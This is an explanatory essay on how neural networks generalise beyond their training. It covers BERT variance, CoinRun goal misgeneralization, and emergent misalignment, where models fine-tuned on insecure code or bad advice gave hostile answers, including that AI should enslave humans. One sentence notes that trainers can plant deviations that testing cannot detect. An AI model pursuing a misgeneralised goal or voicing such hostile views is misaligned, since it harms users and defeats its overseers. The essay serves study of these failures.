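In 2020, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen showed how much a network's behavior can depend on chance. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The copies trained on the same examples and differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

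Alexander D'Amour and a large group of colleagues, mostly at Google, called this problem underspecification in the same year. They found it in image classifiers, medical imaging and language processing, among other areas, and illustrated it with a model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and D is how many days an infection lasts. The growth rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.25 and D is 20, so the early figures fit both pairs equally well. But in the standard model, infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and 48% with the second.

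Unlike the two functions in Kripke's puzzle, the two epidemics will eventually look different, and better data on how long infections last would help distinguish them sooner. The copies of BERT can also be distinguished, because testing them on the right sentences shows which can tell the doctor from the lawyer. Underspecification is a problem of finding out what a network will do, or of getting it to do what we want, and further facts can solve it.

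The same problem can affect the goal a system pursues. In a well-known example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made this less common.

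"Get the coin" and "reach the end" were indistinguishable in the original training levels. But the designers wanted the network to get the coin, and they had written the reward program to give points for the coin and not for reaching the end. Nobody needed to solve Kripke's puzzle to say that the network had learned the wrong goal. The designers lacked a training level in which the two goals required different behavior.

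Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can make it deviate in some ways that no feasible amount of testing would detect.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

In those examples, the network learned a rule that was different from the intended one but no broader. In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task had changed its behaviour far outside that task, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests paired with replies that contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

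The 6,000 examples fit a narrow rule, "write insecure code", a broad one, "harm the user", and any number of rules in between. For comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned, though the code it had learned to write was just as insecure. How the model generalised therefore depended on the reasons given in the requests as well as on the replies.

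Later experiments produced a stronger effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model as small as half a billion weights.

In 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training finds the broad rule when the narrow one fits the examples. They trained a model to give bad advice on one subject only, but had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Compared with this narrow solution, the broad one achieved a lower loss, held up better under random disturbances, and had a larger effect on the model's predictions of ordinary text. Training seems to favour the broad solution because it is more efficient and more stable.

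A plausible explanation is that the model learned to distinguish helpful characters from malicious ones from its training text. A single change can then make all its answers more malicious, whereas the narrow rule also requires it to check whether the question is about medicine. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for part of this explanation in internal patterns associated with a "toxic persona", which helped control the effect. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

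If this is right, the malicious rule is the one with no exception, and the rule people expected has an extra condition, as quus does. A preference for simple functions does not guarantee the intended one. Experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published their results failed to predict emergent misalignment, which suggests that the continuation that seems natural to a person may not be natural for a network. But Soligo, Turner and colleagues could measure losses and change weights to study why the model generalised broadly, and their explanation does not use Kripke's argument.

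### A problem about rules or about induction?

Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, can look like a case Wittgenstein described in *Philosophical Investigations*. A pupil has learned to continue a series by adding 2. After 1,000, he writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 and thinks he is going on in the same way. Pointing to the earlier numbers doesn't change his mind, because he thinks they support what he did.

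In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) apply this part of Wittgenstein's work to machines. They argue that strings of symbols have no intrinsic, unequivocal meaning, and that people use language in regular ways because their communities regulate its use. They conclude that engineers should study what aligns people with one another, and control for the same factors when assembling training data or writing fixed safeguards. They add that successful safety techniques already fit this framework and could benefit from its further detail.

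The proposal is a useful reminder that examples and written instructions don't determine their own interpretation. It also fits successful techniques such as training on people's judgements, which exposes a model to some of the corrections that keep people's use of a word regular. But this fit is weak support for the proposal, because the same techniques also fit the simpler view that more varied examples rule out more unwanted functions, as varying the coin's position did in CoinRun.

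*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes the stronger position that a machine can produce outputs that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. On this view, even a network that added numbers of any length perfectly would not be following a rule if it were outside such a practice. That may be right about rule-following in the full human sense, but it matters less for alignment, since a company wants its model to give the right answers and avoid harm whether or not this counts as following rules. People can also evaluate a deployed model's answers and retrain it, so it isn't obvious that every model is outside the practice.

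The opposing view is that these are ordinary problems of induction. *Filter Equivariant Functions*, for example, treats quus as part of the old problem of induction. An engineer with this view takes the intended rule for granted and asks whether the network will follow it in new cases. She can improve her chances with more varied data, better architectures and a closer look at the weights.

The inductive view fits the failures described here better. The uncertainty was about what the networks would do. Nobody doubted that 33-digit numbers have a sum, that the coin was the goal, or that encouraging AI to enslave humans was a fault. Goodman's riddle about grue emeralds is also about prediction, so it is a closer parallel than quus.

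The Wittgensteinian reading is more useful when the intended rule is unclear. Suppose a company tells its raters to prefer replies that are "helpful but not dangerous", and they agree on thousands of cases. A user far from any doctor then asks how to treat an infected wound with antibiotics meant for cattle, and the raters disagree. More tests can show what the model will reply, but not which reply the instruction requires. The company can consult doctors, decide, and add the case to its guidelines. That settles the case in practice, although Kripke's skeptic could ask what the new guideline means too.
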